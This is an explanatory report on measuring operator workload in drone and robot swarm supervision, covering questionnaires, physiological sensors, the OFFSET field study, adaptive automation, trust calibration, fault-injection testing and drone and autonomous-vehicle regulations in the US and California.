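An operator who has ten other questions waiting, or who has had nothing to do for an hour, can answer even a well-worded question incorrectly. Employers therefore need to know how hard their operators are working. No instrument measures workload directly, so researchers estimate it from what operators report, how well they perform and how their bodies react.

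### Questionnaires

The most common way to measure workload is a questionnaire called NASA-TLX. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they performed. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* drew on 16 experiments that ranged from simple mental tasks to aircraft simulations. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) reports that nearly 10% of the 2024 papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, used the questionnaire.

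Researchers usually combine the six ratings into one score, which can hide what is straining the operator. Suppose one operator gives 90 out of 100 for mental demand, 80 for time pressure, 70 for effort, 40 for frustration, and 10 each for physical demand and performance (a low performance rating means a good performance). Another gives 50 for everything. Both average 50, which doesn't show that the first operator needs fewer decisions an hour. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) concludes that neither standard way of combining the ratings is mathematically meaningful, and recommends analysing the six separately.

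The reversed performance scale also causes mistakes. If the first operator misreads it and answers 90 instead of 10, the average rises from 50 to 63 even though the work hasn't changed. *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026) found that the reversal confuses people, and that the layout of the scales and the rounding of answers also affect the ratings.

Timing is a bigger problem for fleet operators, because their workload can change within a minute and they fill in the NASA-TLX only afterwards. In *SAHRTA*, Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) had 18 people supervise a simulated aircraft for 52.5 minutes, with quiet, normal and very busy periods. Some had software that adapted to their workload. In the very busy periods, those with the software rated their workload at 15.2 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 18.7 for the others. The two groups scored 60.2 and 60.0 on the NASA-TLX at the end, because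 a single rating of the whole session didn't pick up a difference that lasted for only part of it.

Asking operators about their workload while they work gives more detail but interrupts them, and the busiest moments are the hardest to measure. In one shift of the OFFSET field exercise, the experimenter was distracted and missed the only planned round of questions that coincided with a peak in workload.

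### Performance on a second task

Researchers can also give the operator a small extra task, such as pressing a button when a light comes on, to see how much attention the main job leaves free. If the average response slows from one second to three as the fleet grows, the operator probably has less attention to spare, even if the main job still goes well.

The method can miss large changes in workload. Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, asked 14 airline pilots to set a simulated airliner's heading from spoken commands while watching its altitude. At the easiest of four levels, the pilots entered each heading as they heard it. At the hardest, they entered the one from three commands earlier. Their accuracy with the headings fell by 27 percentage points between these levels. Their reaction time to changes in altitude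 showed no significant difference, so the altitude task alone would have made all four levels seem equally demanding.

An artificial task added to measure workload takes attention away from real vehicles, so it is better suited to a simulator. On the job, a company could instead time something operators already do, such as acknowledging that a drone has landed.

### Heart, brain and eye measures

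Hamann and colleagues recorded eight kinds of bodily measure from the same pilots. Four levels of difficulty form six pairs, and the table shows how many of those pairs each measure could tell apart:

| Measure | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|
| The pilot's own rating | 6 of 6 |
| Blood oxygen in the left front of the brain | 5 |
| Heart rate | 4 |
| Electrical brain activity at the best electrode | 3 |
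| Accuracy with the headings | 3 |
| Breathing rate | 1 |
| Skin conductance | 1 |
| Where the pilot looked | 0 |
| Reaction time to altitude changes | 0 |

The pilots' ratings distinguished the difficulty levels best, but the pilots had to know the level to do the task, so their ratings may partly reflect the instructions rather than the workload they felt. Heart rate could not distinguish between the two easiest levels or between the two hardest. It rose by only about 8 beats a minute from the easiest level to the hardest, which is less than the rise that climbing a flight of stairs can cause.

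Gaze probably failed as a measure of workload because the pilots needed the same few instruments at every level of difficulty. *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications* (Singh, Chanel and Roy, 2021) reports an experiment in which harder missions gave people more to look at, and both their eye movements and pupil size changed. A company therefore has to check each measure on its own operators' work before relying on it.

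Sensors also have to work outside the laboratory. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (2026) notes that movement, equipment and weak signals from wearable devices still limit their use in real cockpits and military field conditions. Heart sensors are the most practical. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* describes them as fairly cheap and unobtrusive, and as robust when combined with questionnaires.

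### Models that combine several measures

Software can learn to estimate workload from several measures at once, but its accuracy depends heavily on how researchers test it. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, 14 people flew a simulated plane while responding to requests from three simulated drones. The researchers then tested whether a model could distinguish easy missions from hard ones using heart, brain and eye data.

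When the researchers shuffled each person's data before dividing it into training and test sets, the best model's accuracy was 74.8%. Shuffling puts readings from the same few minutes into both sets, which makes the test too easy. When they trained the models on each person's first two missions and tested them on the last two, the best accuracy was 59.6%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The lower figure is the relevant one for a control room, where software always has to classify readings taken after its training.

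### The OFFSET field study

Adams and colleagues used a combined model in the field in November 2021, when CCAST's operators commanded their swarm in the final OFFSET exercise. The swarm consisted of small commercial drones and wheeled robots that cost about $750 to $3,900 each, plus simulated vehicles that the operator commanded in the same way. Two operators took turns, and the researchers estimated their workload for 12 shifts. Rain moved four of these shifts to a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were simulated. The other eight took place in the mock town. A single operator commanded at most about 90 physical vehicles, plus simulated ones that brought the total above 100. In the last shift, the two operators together commanded 140 physical and 50 simulated vehicles.

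The software estimated workload as follows:

1. A chest strap recorded the operator's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room.
2. Every five seconds, the software used recent readings to estimate four components of workload: cognitive, speech, auditory and physical.
3. The fifth component, visual workload, came from a model of a different task, because an eye tracker didn't fit with the virtual-reality headset.
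4. The software combined the components into a score from 0 to 100. A score of 25 or less counted as underload and 60 or more as overload.

The researchers obtained 12,181 usable estimates, equal to about 17 hours of work:

| Period | Estimates | Overload | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 432 | 70 | 16.2% |
| 16 November, rest of the shift | 1,216 | 57 | 4.7% |
| 17 November, midday shift | 1,250 | 76 | 6.1% |
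| The other ten shifts | 9,283 | 174 | 1.9% |
| All | 12,181 | 377 | 3.1% |

The paper gives the overall share of overload estimates as 3.2%, apparently because it divides the 377 overload estimates by the 11,804 normal ones instead of by the total. None of the estimates indicated underload.

#### How often is "frequently"?

The paper's abstract states that the operators' workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently", while the 3% figure measures the time spent above it. Both can be true if the crossings are brief. For example, an operator who is overloaded for 20 seconds on ten occasions in a two-hour shift spends less than 3% of the shift above the threshold. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. Adams said in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that it lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

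Even a few minutes can matter. The longest spell lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds, long enough for a drone at 15 metres a second to fly 3.8 kilometres. The radio network kept failing, and the operator was trying to get orders through after another restart. Hardly any vehicles were moving, so the spell was unrelated to the size of the swarm. The busiest 35 minutes came on 16 November, when invited visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles as possible moving. The operator usually let blocked vehicles find their own way out, but this time stepped in early to free them.

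#### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates could be too high or too low because the software used a fixed average for the visual component, so it couldn't register moments when the operator had too much or too little to look at. The absence of underload in the estimates is therefore weak evidence that the operators were never bored. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values from the range it had recorded.

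Stress probably pushed some workload estimates too high. At 10:43 on 16 November, the operator rated physical workload at 34 out of 100, but the software estimated it at 63 from heart rate, breathing and posture. The overall score at that time was 60.6, barely above the overload threshold, so some of the measured overload may have been due to stress.

The threshold is uncertain too. The software was trained on data from the SAHRTA experiment, in which people supervised one simulated aircraft, and nobody has shown that a swarm operator starts making mistakes at the same score. A small change in the threshold would greatly change how many estimates exceed it. The estimates averaged 46.6 with a standard deviation of about 6.4, so if they followed a bell curve, about 2% would be above 60 and about 10% above 55.

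The operators' own accounts don't match the scores well either. One operator had 263 of the 377 overload estimates but didn't recall overload ever affecting performance. The other had only 114 but described feeling "red lined" when having to pick each vehicle by hand because the software couldn't be trusted to choose. Both also found it demanding to talk to colleagues while working. One operator recalled "flying blind" at a point when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

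The study shows that two experts' estimated workload stayed mostly below the threshold while they directed about 100 real and simulated vehicles in shifts of up to three and a half hours. Both had helped build the system, had a crew to support them and used the system's display for 3 to 8 hours a week, so the study doesn't show that a newly hired operator could do the same. It also didn't measure how many faults the operators missed during peaks in workload, so it can't establish that short spells of overload are harmless.

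### When the swarm changes size

Drones break down, return to charge or move to another operator, so the size of a swarm can change during a shift. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect workload. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

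In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. Compared with when the number had stayed the same, people generally rated their workload the same or higher after a decrease, and the same or lower after an increase. A clip with 10 drones tended to feel harder after one with 12 than after one with 8. In the second study, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones, with changes of 4 to 16. The pattern held for changes of four but disappeared with larger ones.

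Hunt and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier load persists after a small reduction, small increases let people adjust gradually, and a large jump makes them start afresh. A simpler explanation may be that people kept each rating close to the one they had given a few seconds earlier, unless the swarm had obviously changed. That would produce the same pattern without any lasting mental load.

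The researchers recommend adding drones gradually and using larger changes to clear the remaining load. Adding drones gradually is sensible, but larger changes are risky when the swarm is growing. In the second study, increases of eight or more drones made people less accurate, and some participants said that sudden increases made them feel stressed or panicked. Large reductions are safer, because accuracy improved after them. Giving ten of a struggling operator's 20 drones to a colleague may therefore help more than taking away two at a time.

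This is weak evidence for making decisions about real fleets. The differences were small, the groups had only 16 and 18 people, and software could watch for a missing dot. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that most monitoring can be automated and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems.

### Systems that adapt to workload

Software that detects when an operator is overloaded can take over some of the work or change how it presents information. SAHRTA, a system developed by Heard and colleagues, does both. In a study of the system, participants had to keep a target centred with a joystick, correct warning lights and gauges, manage fuel tanks and answer radio messages, while walking between screens.

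The software estimated the operator's workload every five seconds and predicted their performance a minute ahead on a scale from 0 to 1. After three overload estimates in a row, or if predicted performance fell below 0.70, it automated tasks, but only ones the operator wasn't working on. It returned them after three underload estimates, or when the prediction rose above 0.85. The software also adapted its alerts, for example by delaying a sound while the operator was speaking, and sometimes let operators change radio frequencies by voice instead of by mouse.

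Ten people worked without adaptation. Eight others each tried two of the three adaptive versions. The results for the busy periods were:

| Average result | No adaptation | Automation | Alerts and voice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Lights and gauges corrected in time | 60% | 85% | 76% | 75% |
| Time with fuel at the right level | 68% | 93% | 99% | 61% |
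| Response to radio messages | 9.8 s | 5.1 s | 4.4 s | 3.5 s |

Every version improved overall performance, but using both kinds of adaptation was worse than using either alone. Perhaps too much was changing at once, though with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. The overall score also counts only the tasks left to the person, so the versions with automation are hard to compare with the others. The voice control was simulated. The software accepted any speech as the correct frequency, whereas real speech recognition would sometimes make errors.

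#### The risk of changing things in a crisis

Adaptive software can make a crisis worse by repeatedly taking tasks away and giving them back. Suppose an operator's workload score is 65 and automation lowers it by 20 points. If the software takes over tasks at 60 and returns them whenever the score is below 60, it returns them once the score drops to 45, which pushes the score back to 65 and triggers the automation again. Each time, the operator has to work out who is doing what. To prevent this, the gap between the two thresholds has to be larger than the relief the automation provides. If the software returns tasks only when the score falls below 35, the operator gets them back when their workload without automation would be below 55, too low to trigger the automation again.

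Wrong estimates are another danger. The best model in Singh and colleagues' realistic test was right 60% of the time, and a model with that accuracy would often rearrange the display of an operator who was coping well. *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* warns that its brain and eye measures have not been validated for real-time monitoring or regulating workload.

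Automation can also fail when the operator most needs it. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), people directed a swarm through a language model while sensors tracked their heart rate and skin response. They showed less strain when the swarm carried out its plan without them, and more when the plan failed and they had to consult the model again.

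During an emergency, the safest changes don't alter what the operator is already using. Software can hold back routine messages or send new requests to a colleague without moving a button or closing a window. It should announce any task it takes over and let the operator decide when to take it back. Some improvements can be permanent, such as adding alerts that operators can feel. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that these alerts, with or without a visual signal, improved people's awareness compared with visual alerts alone and did not increase their workload.

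#### Acting before the overload

A forecast would let software make changes while the operator still has time to absorb them. Giolando and Adams (2025), in *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, used data from 64 people doing tasks similar to SAHRTA's. Using the previous four minutes of estimates for all the components, their software forecast overall workload one, two and four minutes ahead. They compared it with simply assuming that workload would stay the same. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in the ranking of high and low moments:

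| Forecast | Software | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute ahead | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 2 minutes ahead | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 4 minutes ahead | 0.62 | 0.14 |

The four-minute result may not hold in real emergencies, which don't follow a regular schedule. The experiment switched between quiet, normal and busy periods every 7.5 minutes, and Giolando and Adams think the software may have used regular cycles in the data. The "true" workload in the comparison also came from a model of the tasks, so the study shows how well one model predicts another, not that acting on the forecasts prevents mistakes.

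### Boredom

People can also miss problems when they have too little to do. In the quiet periods of the SAHRTA experiment, about one light or gauge needed correcting each minute. People working without adaptation corrected only 69% of them within the 15 seconds allowed, compared with 79% in normal periods and 60% in the busiest. Overall performance was still best in the quiet periods, at 0.85 compared with 0.72 in normal ones, so the evidence of harm comes from this one measure.

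The adaptive software helped people catch more of these signals. They corrected 100% of the signals when it gave them the joystick task in quiet periods, and 92% when it changed the alerts instead. Only four people tried each version on its own, but the results suggest that useful work and noticeable alerts can both help.

For the earthquake drones, useful work might mean checking a sample of finished inspections or planning the next day's flights. The operator should be able to stop this work instantly. Invented work is a poor substitute because people soon learn that it doesn't matter.

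The city could also combine quiet districts. If two operators are each busy 10% of the time at night, one of them can supervise both districts and be busy 20% of the time while the other rests. The second operator has to stay close by, since a storm could make both districts busy within minutes.

### Shift length and handover

Fatigue can build up within a couple of hours. In two of the OFFSET shifts, each about two hours long, the operator's fatigue rating rose from 2 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The operator also reported considerable physical fatigue towards the end of shifts longer than three hours, but thought sitting down would have solved it. We can't use these ratings to set a limit for other workplaces, because the team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at an unheated site, seven days a week, and the operator stood in a virtual-reality headset. But the pilots in Hamann and colleagues'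 simulator also became sleepier, from 3.4 to 5.6 on a nine-point scale, during a task of only about an hour.

A company can measure how long its operators stay alert by inserting test alarms and counting how many they catch in each hour of a shift. If they catch 97 of 100 in the first hour, 95 in the second and 86 in the third, they need a break after two hours. Asking them whether they feel tired isn't enough, because a tired person may not notice what they have missed.

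Every break requires a handover, which is risky because the new operator starts without situation awareness. The OFFSET exercise included an unplanned handover on 15 November, when equipment failed and the second operator took over a few minutes into the shift. The researchers recorded no workload data for that shift, so it is unknown how demanding the change was. A planned handover could work like this:

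1. The new operator watches for several minutes while the current one keeps working.
2. The current operator goes through open requests, vehicles with known faults, vehicles held in reserve and orders that will take effect later.
3. The new operator repeats the most urgent points and says which vehicles they are taking.
4. The system records the time of the change and sends all new requests to the new operator.
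5. The previous operator stays until the new one has dealt with the first few requests.

The third step prevents both people from assuming that the other is in charge. If the whole process takes 10 minutes, it uses about 2% of an eight-hour shift but 8% of a two-hour one, which is a drawback of very short shifts. A centre with several operators should stagger its shift changes so that most of the people on duty always know the current situation. If a handover comes due during an emergency, it is usually better to have the new operator help and to postpone the handover.

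### Sharing a fleet among several operators

In the last OFFSET shift, the two operators divided their part of the town into west and east. Only the western operator wore working sensors, and that person's estimated workload never reached the overload threshold. The western operator said that sharing had lowered the workload, and trusted the other to look after the east. The eastern operator felt that sharing had raised it. There was more talk in the room, and it was hard to tell which operator had caused an event near the boundary. Neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. Towards the end, both were sending vehicles to the east side and had to coordinate by voice.

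The low workload estimates don't prove that sharing a swarm works, since the radio failed repeatedly and the operator whose workload was measured was sometimes waiting. But the boundary problem is likely to recur elsewhere. Operators who share a swarm should see each other's planned orders, and one person should have the final say over any vehicle that crosses the boundary.

Operators can also share a single queue, as they do in robotaxi support centres. Suppose two operators each receive 60 requests an hour at random times, and each request takes 30 seconds on average. With separate queues, a vehicle waits an average of 30 seconds for help to begin. If whoever is free takes the next request, the average wait falls to 10 seconds.

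Requests in a shared queue take longer to handle if operators have to learn about an unfamiliar vehicle before they can help it. If this raises the average time per request from 30 seconds to 40, the wait becomes 32 seconds and the advantage over separate queues is gone. At 45 seconds per request, the wait is 58 seconds, almost twice as long as with separate queues. A shared queue therefore suits questions that an operator can answer from a short video, such as which lane traffic cones have closed. When drones work together on a long search, it is better for each operator to keep the same group and pass requests to a colleague only when they can't keep up.

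## Testing the whole team and deciding whether to trust it

The city has now planned how to divide decisions, how many drones to assign to each operator and how to schedule shifts. It still has to test the people, drones and software together, and operators have to learn when to rely on the drones.

### Trust and reliability

Trust is the operator's belief that the drones will do what they should, while reliability is how often the drones do the job correctly in stated conditions. Either can change without the other. A faulty update can make every drone less reliable while operators trust them as much as before, and one spectacular crash can ruin operators' trust in a fleet that is still as reliable as it was.

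Operators have calibrated trust when they rely on the drones as much as the drones' reliability in the current situation justifies. Suppose the software suggests landing spots, and 98% of its suggestions are safe in clear air but only 70% in smoke. Checking a suggestion costs the city $1 of the operator's time, and an unsafe landing costs $30 on average. In clear air, accepting a suggestion unchecked costs an expected 0.02 × $30 = $0.60, so checking isn't worth it. In smoke, the expected cost is 0.30 × $30 = $9, so the operator should check every time. An operator who is told only that the software is right 95% of the time can't tell from that figure when to check.

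Questionnaires measure how much operators trust the drones, and the mission log records what they did. Both matter because an operator who distrusts the drones may still accept every suggestion when there is no time to check. The most informative figures are the shares of right and wrong suggestions that each operator accepts. If 30 of 100 suggestions in smoke are wrong, an operator who accepts all 100 is relying on the software too much. An operator who accepts 66 of the 70 right suggestions and 6 of the 30 wrong ones is doing much better, although both might give the same answer when asked how much they trust the software.

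### What people base their trust on

Operators of a swarm often judge it by how it looks. In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms With Varied Levels of Autonomy* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2019), people supervised simulated robots that searched for targets under manual, shared or automatic control. They based their decisions more on the swarm's physical characteristics than on its performance, which they could not easily see. This is reasonable when nothing better is available, but a swarm can perform badly while looking good, for example by flying in perfect formation over streets it has already searched.

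The obvious remedy is to show operators performance measures, such as the area newly searched in the last five minutes, so that they don't have to learn to judge performance from experience as CCAST's operators did.

The source of trust matters as well as the amount. In *The Reliability and Transparency Bases of Trust in Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) gave 32 people tasks with swarms that varied in reliability and in how much they revealed about their workings. People who trusted the swarm relied on it more and responded faster, whatever the reason for their trust. But trust based on reliability was associated with rejecting fewer of the swarm's errors, and trust based on transparency with rejecting more. These are correlations in a small group, but they fit the problem of automation bias, since a system that is nearly always right gives people little practice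 at catching its mistakes.

Displaying the system's confidence can help operators decide case by case whether to trust it. The best evidence comes from a cockpit study, McGuirl and Sarter's (2006) *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, which tested a program that advised pilots on ice building up on the aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches. One group knew only the program's overall reliability, while the other saw its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and its pilots were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

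Confidence scores are less useful when the person has no other information. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that scores helped people judge when to trust a model's predictions but did not make their joint decisions more accurate. The paper suggests that people also need knowledge the model lacks. A drone that reports 60% confidence in a landing spot should give the operator a way to learn more, such as a second camera angle. Neither experiment used a swarm. An operator can't read 100 changing scores, so the display for a large fleet would probably have to show only the low ones.

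### A test procedure

A team test should start with cheap and safe steps and expose the public only at the end. The city could use these seven:

| Step | What to measure |
|---|---|
| 1. State the task and its limits | Pass marks for each measure below |
| 2. Simulate | Missions that stay within limits, longest wait for help, difference from real flights |
| 3. Inject single and common-cause faults | Missed faults, time to notice, recovery time |
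| 4. Test trained people who did not build the system | Wrong approvals, right suggestions rejected, differences between people |
| 5. Cut communications | Drones that reach a safe state, time to notice the loss, outdated orders carried out |
| 6. Raise the number of drones in steps | All of the above at each fleet size |
| 7. Watch the results in service | Incidents and near misses per 1,000 flights, missed faults in audits, longest wait |

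#### Stating the task and simulating it

A useful statement might be that one operator supervises up to 40 drones, in groups, inspecting buildings by day in winds of up to 10 metres a second. The operator must notice at least 95% of dangerous faults within 30 seconds. The city should write down such pass marks before it sees any results, because a team that has spent a year on a system will be tempted to decide afterwards that 88% is good enough. The statement also records what the tests don't cover, such as flying at night, which a team that passes by day isn't approved to do.

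Simulation can then run thousands of missions to find the combinations that cause trouble, such as a strong wind just as half the fleet is due to land. The city also needs some real flights to check the simulator against. If real drones request help every 200 seconds and simulated ones every 400, the simulated operator has half the work of a real one, and the simulated waiting times are all too short.

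#### Injecting faults

Serious faults occur too rarely for testers to wait for them. If a drone's position sensor fails once in 10,000 flying hours, seeing 300 failures would take 3 million hours, but testers can inject 300 in a few weeks. They should begin with single faults, such as a frozen camera, then give many drones the same fault, such as a position error of 5 metres, because a team that handles single faults well can still fail when many drones share one.

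Response times should be measured from the start of the fault rather than from the alarm. Suppose the alarm sounds 12 seconds after a fault begins, the operator responds at 25 seconds, and the drone is safely on the ground at 80 seconds. The time to notice is 25 seconds and the recovery time is 80 seconds. Timing from the alarm would leave out the 12 seconds the software took to raise it.

Averages are misleading here too. If an operator notices 19 faults in 10 seconds each and the twentieth in five minutes, the average is 24.5 seconds, which is within the 30-second limit. Faults that nobody notices have no detection time, so the average leaves them out and looks better than it should. The city should report the share of all faults that the operator noticed within 30 seconds, counting missed faults as failures.

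#### Testing people who did not build the system

Developers, like the two operators in the OFFSET study, know which warnings matter and which drones misbehave. The city needs results from people with the same training as its future staff, and from enough of them to reveal differences between operators. If ten operators face 30 faults each and miss 12 in total, the average miss rate is 4%. But one person may have missed all 12, which is 40% of the faults that person faced. The remedy would be more training or a different job for that operator. If the 12 misses were spread across the group, they would suggest a problem with the display.

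Testers should include some suggestions they know are wrong, to measure how often the operator approves them, and should replay the same faults with no operator. Suppose the software alone prevents harm in 170 of 200 cases and the team prevents it in 185, a net gain of 15 from adding the operator. If the log shows that 5 of the team's 15 failures happened because the operator intervened in cases the software would have handled correctly, giving the operator better information might raise the total to 190.

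#### Cutting communications

Testers should cut the link to one drone, then to a group, then to the whole fleet, without warning the operator. They should also try partial failures, such as a link that carries the drones' messages but not the operator's orders. They should measure how many drones reach a safe state by themselves and how long the operator takes to realise that the display is out of date. Parking 40 drones safely is a different task from parking one, because they may all choose the same clear ground.

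Restoring the link can also cause harm by delivering outdated orders. If the operator orders a drone into an empty building at 10:00 and the order arrives at 10:20, a rescue crew may be inside by then. The drones should carry out zero outdated orders.

#### Raising the numbers

The city should repeat the tests with 10, 20, 30 and 40 drones, and move up only after the team has passed. The number of faults and requests per drone has to stay the same, so that a fleet twice as large produces twice as many, unlike in the Wing study. The results might look like this, with 60 faults at each size:

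| Drones | Faults missed or noticed too late | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 14 seconds |
| 20 | 1 | 19 seconds |
| 30 | 2 | 34 seconds |
| 40 | 8 | 95 seconds |

The team fails the test with 40 drones, with failures in 13% of trials. With 30 drones it appears to pass, with failures in 3%, but two failures in 60 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 10%, so the city needs more trials before it approves 30. The city should also have the team practise going back from 30 drones to 20, because operators will have to do this when conditions are bad.

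#### Watching the results in service

Real faults are rarer in service than in a test, and operators are less alert. The city should keep planting occasional test faults, check a random sample of approvals and record near misses. It should also decide beforehand what will make it shrink the fleet, such as two collisions avoided by luck in one month. After a major software update, it should repeat the relevant tests, since earlier results may no longer apply.

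### How little a clean trial proves

Suppose the team flies 300 test missions without a serious failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean missions in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. That is unlikely but possible, so the trial can't rule out a rate near 1% with more than 95% confidence. The general calculation finds the rate p at which n clean trials would have a 5% chance:

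(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a city that flies 1,000 missions a day:

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every 100 days |

The true failure rate may be far below the 1% upper limit, but 300 missions without a failure aren't enough to show that. One failure in those 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. If the developers then fixed the cause, they couldn't delete the failure and keep the other 299 missions as evidence, because the fix would have changed the system.

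The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real service. Three hundred flights by one operator in good weather prove little about other operators or storms. The independence assumption is least safe for common-cause failures, which can affect the whole fleet at once. If the 300 flights were three launches of 100 drones each, they count as only three trials for these failures. If none of the three launches has a fleet-wide failure, the true rate could still be as high as 63% of launches, because at that rate three launches in a row would avoid one about 5% of the time (0.37^3).

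Injecting faults yields more evidence from the same effort. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs in one mission in 1,000. If operators handle 300 injected faults without a miss, they probably miss fewer than 1% of such faults, or fewer than one per 100,000 missions. Showing this with ordinary missions would take 300,000 missions without a miss. The estimate holds only if the fault's frequency is known and the injected faults are as hard to notice as real ones. It doesn't cover faults that nobody has thought to inject.

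### What regulators require

Few regulators set a number of vehicles per operator. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Rules | Vehicles per person | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US, small drones (Part 107) | One, unless the regulator grants a waiver | In force |
| US, drones beyond sight (Part 108) | As many as the person can manage safely | Proposed |
| California, driverless vehicles | No number | In force |
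| Germany, autonomous vehicles | No number | In force since 2021 |
| China, driverless taxis | Three, under guidance from 2023 | Since loosened |

#### US drones

US companies currently need waivers or exemptions to have one person fly several drones or fly them beyond that person's sight. The Federal Aviation Administration published a proposal to replace these with general rules, called Part 108, on 7 August 2025 (FAA (2025)). Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and is legally due by 7 December. The agency had not issued it as of 3 December, so Part 108 is not yet binding.

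The proposal would give each drone flight an operator, called a flight coordinator, who oversees it and can intervene. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a company could assign a coordinator only as many drones as the person can safely manage in both normal conditions and emergencies. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the agency would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case and would not require coordinators to hold a pilot's certificate. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, a trade commentary, interprets the draft as still limiting some operations to one drone per supervisor.

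The proposal's better-known numbers are limits on a company's fleet. Under a permit, the simpler type of approval, a company could have up to 100 active drones for parcel delivery, 25 for surveying and 10 for agriculture, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). A larger fleet would need a certificate, which brings closer oversight and requires a formal safety management system. These caps don't limit each operator's workload, because a delivery company with 100 active drones would be within its cap whether it had 20 operators or one.

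A duty to assign only as many drones as a person can manage is more sensible than a fixed ratio, because the right number depends on the task. But the duty is only useful if there is good evidence of how many drones a person can manage. The mention of emergencies is the most useful part, because it would let the agency ask for results from common-cause tests, which a team that copes well on ordinary days is most likely to fail. Companies would also have to report lost communications, unplanned landings and damage above $500, but the fact sheet's list of reports doesn't include how often coordinators intervene.

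#### California's rules for remote staff

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether driverless vehicles may use public roads, adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Some took effect at once and others in the following months, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules distinguish remote drivers from remote assistants, and the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* applies the requirements for both to vehicles in commercial service.

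Companies in California must train and certify remote staff for their tasks, according to the State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Staff must be able to immobilise a vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from emergency crews. They also need a valid driving licence, and the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour period, but remote drivers of cars have no such limit. The summary mentions no maximum number of vehicles per person.

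Since 1 July 2026, companies have also had to staff an emergency line so that someone who knows the vehicle's situation answers within 30 seconds. The rule was not yet in force during the December 2025 blackout. Unlike a staffing ratio, it sets a result that a city can test by calling the line during an exercise.

#### Test miles and the safety case

A company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can put ordinary cars into commercial service. These miles prove little, because by the rule of three, a car that drives 50,000 miles without a serious failure could still have a true failure rate of one in about 16,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would have 240 serious failures a week. To show a death rate below one in 100 million miles, roughly the rate on US roads, a company would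 need to drive 300 million miles without a death.

The miles are therefore a minimum, and most of the evidence has to come from the safety case, a structured argument that the vehicles and their operation are safe. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that the safety case must cover at least 14 areas and that the DMV will evaluate its substance, with outside experts if necessary. The DMV must be satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, so the DMV can decide whether to require tests of the whole support centre.

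The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, area or hours. Before, its only formal penalties were suspending or revoking the permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% fleet reduction with the robotaxi company Cruise. The new powers suit a fleet that grows in steps, because the regulator can return it to the previous step.

#### Which stops a company must report

California has two definitions of a stopped vehicle, and they give very different counts. The Public Utilities Commission, which licenses the passenger service, counts stops of two minutes or more that require outside help. The DMV counts an "immobilization" only if a vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. Advice from a remote assistant doesn't count as driving.

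Under the DMV's definition, fewer than 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the blackout would have counted as immobilizations, because the other cars drove on by themselves. The definition excludes a car that waits for an operator's answer and then drives off, however long it waited. The Commission's count includes such cars, but Waymo normally keeps that count confidential and released the blackout figure as an exception.

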